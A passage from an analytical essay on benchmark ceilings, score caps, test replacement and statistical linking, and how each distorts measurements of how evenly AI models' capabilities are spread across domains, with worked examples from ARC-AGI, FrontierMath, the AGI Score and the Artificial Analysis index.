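Part of the fall is nevertheless real. A rise from 41% to 75% on ARC-AGI-1 is a large improvement in the middle of the scale, where the test is most sensitive. The gain in log-odds was also larger for the visual puzzles, at 1.5 against 1.0 for mathematics, which narrowed the gap between the tests from 2.4 to 1.8. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that the next version improved on a harder test too, scoring 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's result. So Gemini 3 Pro was probably somewhat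 more even than its predecessor on these two skills, but by less than the index suggests. The ratio between the error rates, however, barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12% of the maths problems and 59% of the visual puzzles wrong, a ratio of 4.9, and Gemini 3 Pro got 5% and 25% wrong, a ratio of 5.0.

Morris and colleagues present the example only as an illustration of the method. They say that they aren't endorsing the two benchmarks, and they leave the measurement of actual models to future research.

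The last row of the table shows a different problem. As models approach perfect scores on both tests, the index approaches 0.47, a value that depends only on how the human test-takers scored. A perfect score is 2.50 human standard deviations above the mean on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that gets everything right still looks jagged. Frontier models are already close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1, the visual test. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to pass 90%, with 90.5%. The top score has since reached 98.5%. Any model with that score and a perfect AIME result has an index of 0.50, however good it is at mathematics that AIME doesn't test.

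The choice of human group also matters. Ordinary adults would solve few AIME problems and their scores would probably vary little, so both Geminis would have much higher maths z-scores if measured against them. The clipping, rather than the test, would then most likely limit the z-scores.

### Ceilings set by definition

Clipping creates a ceiling even when the test has plenty of headroom. Suppose three successive models have unclipped z-scores in two domains of 4 and 1, 6 and 2, and 9 and 3. Without clipping, the jaggedness index doubles from 1.5 to 3. With a limit of 3, the strong domain counts as 3 every time and the index falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0, even though the third model is six human standard deviations better in one domain than in the other.

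For Gemini 3 Pro, the clip alone would have kept the index from exceeding 1.26, so a harder maths test could not have fixed the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They clip because superhuman results would otherwise dominate the index, and because the z-score could become infinite on tasks that no person can do. They suggest tying the limit to a meaningful level of human performance, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). That would make the limit easier to interpret, but every domain past it would still get the same score. They also mention the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that resists outliers without a fixed limit. Because it resists outliers, it also barely changes when a single domain scores far above the rest, which is one of the things a measure of jaggedness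 should detect.

A cap can also be part of a score's definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10% of a total "AGI Score". Full marks mean human-level proficiency, so a model earns no extra credit for exceeding it.

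| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These seem to be the latest official scores. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the published table. It would also be hard to fill in a column for GPT-6 Astra from public results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence and notes that nobody had directly tested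 it on some of the proposed dimensions.

So far, the capped scores have moved further apart. If each domain is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, their standard deviation rises from 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, mainly because mathematics, reading and writing rose sharply while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. The cap can only have made this increase look smaller, because GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and may be well past the human standard in them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AIs are far smarter than well-educated people on some specific tasks.

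From here on, the cap reduces the spread instead. A model with a total of 90% could still be very uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of one that scores 0% on long-term memory storage. If it scores 100% in the other nine domains, the standard deviation is 30 points, about the same as GPT-5's. At a total of 95%, the most uneven profile possible is 100% in nine domains and 50% in the tenth, which gives a standard deviation of only 15 points. At 100%, the spread must be zero. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that some model will reach 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in a note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). If one does, its capped spread will be at most about half of GPT-5's, whatever happens to the uncapped spread.

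Whether a cap at human level is legitimate depends on the question. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequacy in every core faculty with no crippling gap. On that view, surplus ability in mathematics can't make up for amnesia, so a measure of generality should exclude the surplus. The spread of capped scores is then a reasonable measure of how unevenly a model falls short of people. It can't show whether a model's strengths and weaknesses are converging, because the cap removes information about strengths above human level. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which at least shows how many domains have reached the cap.

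ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, has a similar limit. It scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes to finish each level with a human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) describes the official scorer as squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions and capping the score for each level at 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 100 gets 1% for the level, and one that takes 5 would get 400% without the cap. A second cap limits the score for each game to 100%.

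ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort and with the adapter that preserves its reasoning, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. Without the caps, a level completed with 51.7% fewer actions would score about 430%. Astra's official score in that run was 98.6%, so a later model that needed half as many actions as Astra could gain at most 1.4 points.

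The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defends the cap on individual levels with the example of a model that finds a 2-action exploit on a level where people need 20, a result that could dominate the average for the whole game. The concern is sensible, but designers can choose how high to set the cap. AI GameStore, another benchmark that *VISTA* uses, sets median human performance at 100 and caps scores only at 10,000. This leaves far more room for superhuman play but lets a single unusual result weigh more heavily. Publishing the raw action counts next to a capped headline score, as ARC Prize did for Astra, avoids most of the trade-off.

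### When a full score is real mastery

One objection is that this approach treats every high score as suspect, even though some skills can be fully mastered. A person who can spell every word in a language can't get any better at spelling. If a model masters spelling first and punctuation later, the gap between the two has really closed, and correcting for a ceiling would produce a lead in spelling that doesn't exist.

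The objection holds for *bounded domains*, where performance can reach a level that leaves nothing to improve. Some of the narrow abilities in the AGI definition are probably bounded, such as recognising which letter is missing from a common word. One way to check is to ask experts for a harder question that still clearly belongs to the domain. If they can only come up with trick questions or questions that test something else, the domain is probably bounded.

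Mathematics fails that check easily. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a total of 100% represents mastery of the abilities they test, and their mathematics domain covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-5 got full marks in that domain in 2025. Later OpenAI models have nearly maxed out FrontierMath Tier 4, but the AGI Score cannot reflect that progress. GPT-5 may well have mastered the school and undergraduate material in the definition, but that material is only part of mathematics. AIME has the same kind of ceiling.

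In other cases the limit lies partly in the task itself. Each ARC-AGI-3 level has a shortest solution, and no player can use fewer actions than that. Astra's near-perfect score therefore reflects mastery of these games, and its performance went beyond the human level at which scores are capped. But ARC Prize cautions that the benchmark is tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. AI may have nearly mastered puzzle games in this format, but it still has much room to improve at exploring unfamiliar environments.

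Even in a bounded domain, a full score is weaker evidence of mastery than it looks. A model that answers all 15 questions on a test correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 questions, all answered correctly. The questions also have to be new to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers sometimes train on material very similar to a test, and they recommend rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones to check whether the model still scores as well. They regard a high score on any one dataset as usually necessary for mastery of a task but not sufficient.

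Kelly and colleagues tested mastery directly on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Their benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, which would normally be taken for saturation. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the average for those five dropped to 85.8%.

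Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A profile built from single attempts could therefore show visual and verbal skills both near 100% while one of them was still much less reliable. The paper's figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong. This selection has less effect on the finding that high single-attempt scores can hide inconsistency.

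Convergence at the top is therefore real when the domains are bounded, the tests cover them, and the models keep succeeding on fresh questions and repeated attempts. When two domains meet those conditions, the shrinking gap in points is accurate, and the few remaining errors are the main thing left to track. If only the weak domain is bounded, its full score doesn't show how far the strong one has pulled away. If every domain in a test portfolio is bounded, any models that keep improving will eventually show convergence, so the choice of domains can determine the result in advance.

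## Working out what replacing a test does to the gap

When strong models score near a test's ceiling, its users usually replace it with a harder one. This *turnover* immediately changes the measured gap between domains, often in a predictable direction. Tests tend to reach their ceiling first in the domain where models are strongest, so that domain tends to get a new test sooner. People choose the new test because current models fail much of it, so the strong domain's score drops from very high to middling or low, while the weak domain keeps its old test and score.

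The starting score is therefore low because of how the questions were selected. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a "hard subset" of CritPt v2, a physics test, for version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which averages many benchmarks. The full test has 70 research-level questions, and the subset drops the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can reliably solve the 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full test. Dropping the easy questions would then lower Astra's physics score by 12 points and nearly double its lead over Opus 5.5, from 6 points to 11.

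Some test users choose tests because they show differences between models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced two of the index's tests in June 2026, it said that the new versions "better separate frontier models". A test chosen for that reason will tend to show wide differences when it is introduced, regardless of how the models have changed.

### A gap that changes sign

Suppose a strong domain starts at an ability of 2 and a weak one at 0, and both gain one unit a year. Each domain's first test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Whenever a score passes 95%, testers switch that domain to a test that is 3 units harder. The gap in the table is the strong domain's score minus the weak domain's, in percentage points.

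| Year | Ability (strong, weak) | Strong domain's score | Weak domain's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0 | 88% | 50% | +38 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 95% | 73% | +22 |
| 1, after the strong domain's test changes | 3, 1 | 50% | 73% | −23 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 73% | 88% | −15 |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 88% | 95% | −7 |
| 3, after the weak domain's test changes | 5, 3 | 88% | 50% | +38 |

The strong domain is 2 units ahead the whole time, but when its test changes, its score falls by 45 points and it looks like the weaker domain. Its score stays lower until the weak domain's test changes too, and then the cycle repeats.

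The trend an analyst finds in this series depends on the dates compared. From year 0 to year 3, just before the second switch, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 7, which looks like strong convergence. From then to the end of year 4, just before the next switch, it grows from 7 points to 22, which looks like growing jaggedness. An analyst has to compare the same point in two cycles to see that nothing has changed.

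A measure of spread that ignores direction, such as the standard deviation, hardly changes at the first switch. The two domains swap places, but the size of the gap between them only goes from 22 points to 23. Publishing the domain scores alongside the spread would reveal the swap.

Converting scores to log-odds removes the squeeze near the ceiling but doesn't solve this problem. The gap in log-odds is 2 until the strong domain's test changes, then −1 until the weak domain's test changes, then 2 again. A log-odds gap tracks ability only while both tests stay the same.

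In the example, the strong domain looks weaker for two years out of every three. With a true lead of 1 unit instead of 2, it would look weaker for only one year in three. Over a full cycle, both domains' scores run through the same values between 50% and 95%, so the average gap is zero however large the true lead is. Replacing tests regularly keeps every domain in the same band of scores, so the evidence of a lead is in the dates on which tests change. If the strong domain began to improve twice as fast, its scores would stay in the same band, but each of its tests would last half as long.

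### Which tests leave, and when

Artificial Analysis's version history for its index shows how quickly tests can be replaced in a domain where models are strong. Two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, left the index in August 2025. AIME 2025 replaced them and lasted about five months. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed in the index until September 2026.

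Since AIME 2025 was removed in January 2026, the index has had no test devoted to mathematics, although some of its broader tests include mathematical questions. Removing a domain's test without replacing it makes a model's profile look more even if the model is strong in that domain. For example, a model that scores 98%, 70% and 50% in three domains has a standard deviation of about 20 points. Without the first domain, the standard deviation falls to 10, although the model is as uneven as before.

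Tests are also replaced for reasons other than saturation. In August 2026, the Substack author datamager estimated when each test in the index would become too easy, and expected 𝜏³-Banking, a customer-support test, and SciCode, a scientific programming test, to last beyond 2028. Artificial Analysis dropped both within about two months. When it announced the version that removed 𝜏³-Banking, it said it wanted less saturation, more realistic tasks, and more private tests, which are harder to game.

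Testers may replace a weak domain's test well before scores reach its ceiling, which complicates the simple series. If the new test is harder, the weak domain's score drops and the gap widens. An analyst therefore needs to know when and why testers made each switch, and can't assume that high scores triggered them all.

### From competition mathematics to FrontierMath

Mathematics is a real example of a domain that can change places when its test is replaced. In the two-test illustration by Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a visual test, so mathematics led by 47 points. Epoch AI lists two June 2025 versions of the same model at 10% and 11% on FrontierMath, which contains research-level problems. Replacing AIME with FrontierMath therefore turns the 47-point lead into a deficit of about 30 points.

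The same thing happens with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It gets full marks in mathematics and 4 out of 10 in visual processing under the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 25% on FrontierMath and up to 66% on a visual test about simple physical scenarios. Mathematics is the stronger domain by a wide margin on the first pair of tests but the weaker one on the second. The visual tests differ too, so the reversal isn't due to the change in mathematics tests alone.

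FrontierMath then went through the same cycle as the tests before it. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data, except the last, which OpenAI reported for Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level.

| Model | Date of version | FrontierMath score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 9% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | up to 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% (Tier 4) |

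OpenAI describes Tier 4 as saturated. In less than two years, mathematics has thus gone from a strength on AIME to an apparent weakness on FrontierMath and back to a strength. The rise from 0% to 98% reflects a large, real improvement, but the apparent weakness arose because a harder test was introduced.

### The ARC-AGI series

In the ARC-AGI series, the weaker domain got harder tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on AIME 2025 and 75% on ARC-AGI-1, so mathematics led by 20 points. Google's figures imply that the same model scored less than 39% on ARC-AGI-2. Replacing ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2 therefore widens the gap from 20 points to more than 56.

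The gap shrinks from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro when both models are measured on ARC-AGI-1, but it grows if ARC-AGI-2 replaces ARC-AGI-1 for the newer model only.

Scores fell even further with ARC-AGI-3, to below 1% at its launch. GPT-6 Astra then reached 99.9% with the reasoning-preserving adapter. Within months, reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles went from almost 100 points behind a nearly perfect mathematics score to level with it.

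Some of the initial deficit came from the scoring rule, which heavily penalises models that need more actions than people. Models may have had more ability at launch than their scores suggest, though scores below 1% may also partly reflect an inability to finish levels. The size of the rise can't show how much general puzzle-solving ability changed, because scores started at the test's floor and are now at its ceiling.

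### Academic knowledge tests

MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, and tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam followed. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes MMLU-Pro as having 12,000 graduate-level questions with ten answer options each, compared with four in MMLU. The extra options alone would lower the average score of a model that guessed every answer by 15 points, from 25% to 10%.

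GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions, on which experts with PhDs average 65%. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. The December 2024 version of o1 reached 76% or 77%, and GPT-5 reached 85% in August 2025. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) considered the test saturated and had removed it.

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be the final closed-ended academic test. Artificial Analysis now labels it "legacy", and in October 2026 switched to HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% at the switch, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. An analyst who plotted "academic knowledge" from 2023 by always using the current test would see a line that repeatedly rises and then drops when the test changes, even though models improved throughout.

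### The same models under different index versions

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026 and rescored existing models each time. This makes the index a natural experiment, because a model's score can change when the model itself doesn't. The company's article archive, copies of the leaderboard and news reports preserve scores from before and after some of the changes.

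In January 2026, version 4.0 removed AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and the coding test LiveCodeBench, and added tests of professional work, factual recall and physics. VentureBeat reported that the top models had scored 73 on the previous version and now scored 50 or below. Aigazine listed Gemini 3 Pro at 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 70 on the old version. On the new one they scored 48 and 49, which put Claude ahead.

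The next table compares scores before and after later changes. The scores before the June change come from leaderboard copies in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). For the September change, the earlier scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), except for DeepSeek's, which Willison (2026) reported in August.

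| Version change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1, June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 |
| 4.0 to 4.1, June | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| 4.0 to 4.1, June | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 |
| 4.0 to 4.1, June | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| 4.0 to 4.1, June | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3, September | GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
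| 4.1.1 to 4.3, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3, September | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 |

Scores fell by different amounts, from 5 to 17 points, so the gaps between models changed too. In June, the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 10. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 lost its 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, and Astra gained a 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

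The September changes took four days. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra and its predecessor Sol had the same score. On 4 September it introduced version 4.2 of its index, which put Astra 4 points ahead, and on 7 September version 4.3 widened the lead to 6 points. Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent model launches, so the timing was deliberate. Someone who compared the two models on launch day would have concluded that OpenAI had made no overall progress, but the same comparison the following week would have shown a clear improvement.

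The new, harder tests explain only part of the gap's jump from 0 to 4 points. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, with a weight of 15%. Astra beat Sol on it by about 85 rating points. The index converts 2,000 rating points to 100 ordinary points, so that lead is 4.25 points on the test and adds about 0.6 to the gap on the index. The other new test, GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long documents, has a weight of 10%. Astra led Sol by 5 points on it, which adds another 0.5. Together, the new tests account for a little over 1 point. Most of the rest must come from rounding, the removal of GPQA Diamond, new weights for the existing tests and changes in grading.

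Artificial Analysis also changed the index in August 2026 without replacing any benchmarks, which provides a rough control. It upgraded the AI models that grade some answers and moved 𝜏³-Banking to a corrected version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. Routine maintenance of this kind therefore can't explain the much bigger shifts in June and September.

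A claim that models are converging can also depend on the version. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (July 2026) noted that the top three models came from three different companies and were only 3 points apart, with Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57. Under version 4.3, the same three scored 50, 47 and 44, so the gap between first and third doubled to 6 points.

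Version 5 widened other gaps. The best open-weights model, one whose weights people can download, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest and highest reasoning effort grew from 10 points to 20. But a new version can also raise scores. GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen from 61 to 53 in early September, and it rose to 57 in version 5.

The index is mainly meant for comparing current models, so none of this means it is badly made. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to follow capability over time. Joining index scores from different versions into one line is a mistake. As datamager points out, the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although the models had improved.

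### Spread across domains

The index totals show gaps between models, not how uneven a single model's capabilities are. Artificial Analysis' version announcements don't give a complete set of component scores for the same model under two versions, so they can't be used to calculate how the spread of its scores changed.

Raschka's (2026) gallery of language models provides some of the missing data by storing category profiles separately for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0. For example, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general ability under version 5.0, a standard deviation of 10.8 points. Even a complete pair of profiles would have to be compared with care, because Artificial Analysis also regrouped its tests. It moved GDP.pdf from the general category to knowledge work, which can change a model's profile even if all its test results stay the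 same.

The component scores for version 5 do show how much replacing one test can matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that it scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, the other coding test. The table shows the model's profile with each test as the measure of coding.

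| Domain | Test | With Terminal-Bench 4.0 | With FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | As in the column heading | 67% | 25.5% |
| Physics | CritPt v2 hard subset | 45% | 45% |
| Academic questions | HLE-Diamond | 37% | 37% |
| Scientific research tasks | Terminal-Bench-Science | 34% | 34% |
| Standard deviation | | 12.9 points | 7.0 points |

Coding is the model's best domain in one profile and its worst in the other. Here the harder test makes the profile look more even, because it brings an unusually high score closer to the rest. A harder test in the strong domain can therefore narrow the gap, erase it or reverse it, depending on how far the score falls. Version 5 uses both coding tests, which reduces the effect but makes the result depend on their weights.

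### When the new test measures something else

One objection is that a harder test may not measure the same ability, in which case the gap after a replacement is no more accurate than the gap before it. Artificial Analysis described version 4.1 as a shift towards "agentic" work, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. A model that answers short questions well may be bad at planning, recovering from errors or keeping track of files. Testing it on those skills reveals a different weakness and gives little evidence about whether the old gap was real.

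Much of the turnover in the index fits this description. AIME answers are whole numbers between 0 and 999, and SciCode tasks require short pieces of scientific code. FrontierCode 2.0 uses tasks from real software projects, and each change is graded on whether a maintainer would accept it, not just whether the code runs. Testing conditions also changed, because Artificial Analysis switched the software that connects models to the tasks when Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1.

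Sometimes most of the change in the gap comes from the new test's scoring rule. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks with 1,275 criteria, or nearly 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% in September 2026. If it had the same, independent chance of meeting each criterion, that score would mean it met about 92% of them. The real criteria are neither equally difficult nor independent, but the calculation shows how a model can look very weak in a domain even when it meets most of the criteria. Comparing this score with one from a test that gives partial credit would exaggerate the gap between domains.

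The gap also depends on the mix of questions. HLE-Diamond has equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra scored 50%. If 80% of the questions were about reasoning, Astra's total would rise from 64% to about 72%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 4 points to less than 2.

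An analyst can check for a change of content by comparing the order of the models on the two tests. If the tests measure the same ability and differ only in difficulty, a stronger model should do better on both, apart from chance, though the size of its lead may change. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from more than 2 points behind Kimi K2.6 to 1 point ahead, a change small enough that chance may have contributed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the two coding tests are much stronger evidence. It led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored 20.5 points less than Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, so the two tests probably measure partly different skills.

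However, a change of content can't explain every wide gap on new tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29 points behind the leader on Terminal-Bench-Science, which involves long research tasks, and 31 points behind on HLE-Diamond, which still consists of short academic questions. The CritPt subset shows that difficulty and selection can be enough to widen a gap, even when every remaining question comes from the same test.

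As the objection says, a new test doesn't automatically reveal the true gap, but the old test may understate it because of a ceiling. Which gap is relevant depends on the claim. Competition problems remain the right test of whether models have mastered competition mathematics, and a near-perfect score is an acceptable end to that series. To find out whether models can do mathematical research, evaluators need research problems and must start a new series when they introduce them.

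The jump on replacement day is not a change in the models in either case. A chart should therefore show a break wherever a test or its scoring changes, and include the old and new scores of every model that took both. If only the newest models took the new test, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from the test and how much from the models.

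## Putting old and new tests on one scale

A trend can continue across a change of tests if some models took both the old test and the new one. A model's ability is the same on both, so any difference between its two scores must come from the tests or from chance. *Linking* uses these shared models, or questions that appear on both tests, to place the tests on one scale.

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1, so a model's score in log-odds equals its ability minus the test's difficulty. The old test has a difficulty of 0, and the new test's difficulty is unknown. A model scores 88.1% on the old test, which is 2 in log-odds, so its ability is 2. It scores 11.9% on the new test, which is −2 in log-odds, so the new test's difficulty must be 4. The whole 76-point fall in score therefore counts as a difference in difficulty between the tests, not as a loss of ability.

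A stronger model scores 98.2% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The log-odds are 4 and 0, and adding each test's difficulty (0 for the old test, 4 for the new one) gives an ability of 4 both times. A third model, released later, takes only the new test and scores 73%, which implies an ability of 5. The best result would drop from 98.2% to 73% on a chart of raw scores, but it rises from 4 to 5 on the linked scale.

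### Errors in the link

Linking can't restore the precision that a test loses near its ceiling. For a test with *n* questions, slope *a* and a score of *p*, the standard error of the estimated ability is:

standard error = 1 / (a × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

If each test has 500 questions, the stronger model's scores of 98.2% on the old test and 50% on the new one both give an ability estimate of 4. The standard error of that estimate is 0.34 on the old test and 0.09 on the new one, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 4.7 on the old test and from 3.8 to 4.2 on the new one. The old test would need about 7,000 questions to match the new test's precision.

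The best models for linking are therefore those that score well away from the ceiling of the old test and the floor of the new one. If the only shared model is the one that scored 98.2% on the old test and 50% on the new one, the estimate of the new test's difficulty has a standard error of 0.35. With the model that scored 88.1% and 11.9%, it is 0.20. An error in this estimate shifts every later result on the new test by the same amount, so it shrinks only with more shared models, not with more new ones. In a comparison of domains, such an error looks like a sudden change in the gap between them on the day the test changes, which is the artifact that linking is supposed to remove.

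Faulty questions can cause larger errors than chance. If the answer key is wrong on five of the old test's 500 questions, the test's ceiling is 99%, and a score of 98.2% implies an ability of 4.8 instead of 4. Graders can also penalise one model's habits. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a GSM8K maths question whose grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A model that always writes the cents would look too weak on GSM8K, and using that model to link GSM8K to another test would make the other test look easier than it is.

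Linking also assumes that both tests measure the same ability, which the coding tests Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 probably don't. If both have a slope of 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores of 67% on Terminal-Bench and 25.5% on FrontierCode imply that FrontierCode is 1.8 units harder. Claude Opus 5.5's scores of at most 67% on Terminal-Bench and 46% on FrontierCode imply a difference of at most 0.9 units. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which model links the tests. When estimates from several shared models differ by more than chance would explain, no single difference in difficulty can link the tests.

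### Fitting many tests at once

In a table of real results with a row for each model and a column for each test, most cells are empty. Exam boards have the same problem, because no student takes every exam. They solve it with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate both the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same results.

The theory also helps testers avoid ceilings by showing which questions are most informative about a given test-taker. In exams such as the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, software chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Truong and colleagues report that about 31 questions chosen this way from the 4,985 in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, were enough to estimate a model's ability with 95% reliability.

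Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The paper is a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and its equation is the logistic curve again:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores because those do little to connect the benchmarks.

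The fitting starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Because the values are fitted together, two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The fit uses no release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year.

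The scale's zero point and unit are conventions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the first version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. A different reference benchmark would have changed both numbers and the difference between them, but not the ratio of that difference to the differences between other models.

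Epoch AI's Capabilities Index grew out of this method. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with a score. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable score counts as 1. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its questions outside Tier 4, so the highest achievable score on those questions is about 57%, and a raw score of 30% counts as about 53%.

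The current fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best guess. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. Results near a ceiling or floor still count for models that qualify, but no model's place on the index can depend on them alone.

A test's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability, matters as much as its difficulty. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI-1 is much steeper. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI-1 but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Someone comparing only the raw gains would conclude that puzzle-solving had improved more than twice as fast as machine learning.

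The scale is least reliable for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had done well on them yet and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve near the floor. Later results correct such errors, but each refit can also change old models' positions on the scale, even when their own benchmark results haven't changed.

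### Anchoring on models instead of questions

An alternative is to freeze the old scores. In August 2026, an individual analyst put four versions of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on one scale, using archived copies of the leaderboard. The analyst kept the scores of models already on the scale, used their results on each new test to determine its difficulty, and then used the test to place newer models.

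The analyst set OpenAI's o1 at 1200. On that scale, GPT-5 is at 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol is at 1900, so the best available model's rating rose by about 330 points in a year, while the top published score fell.

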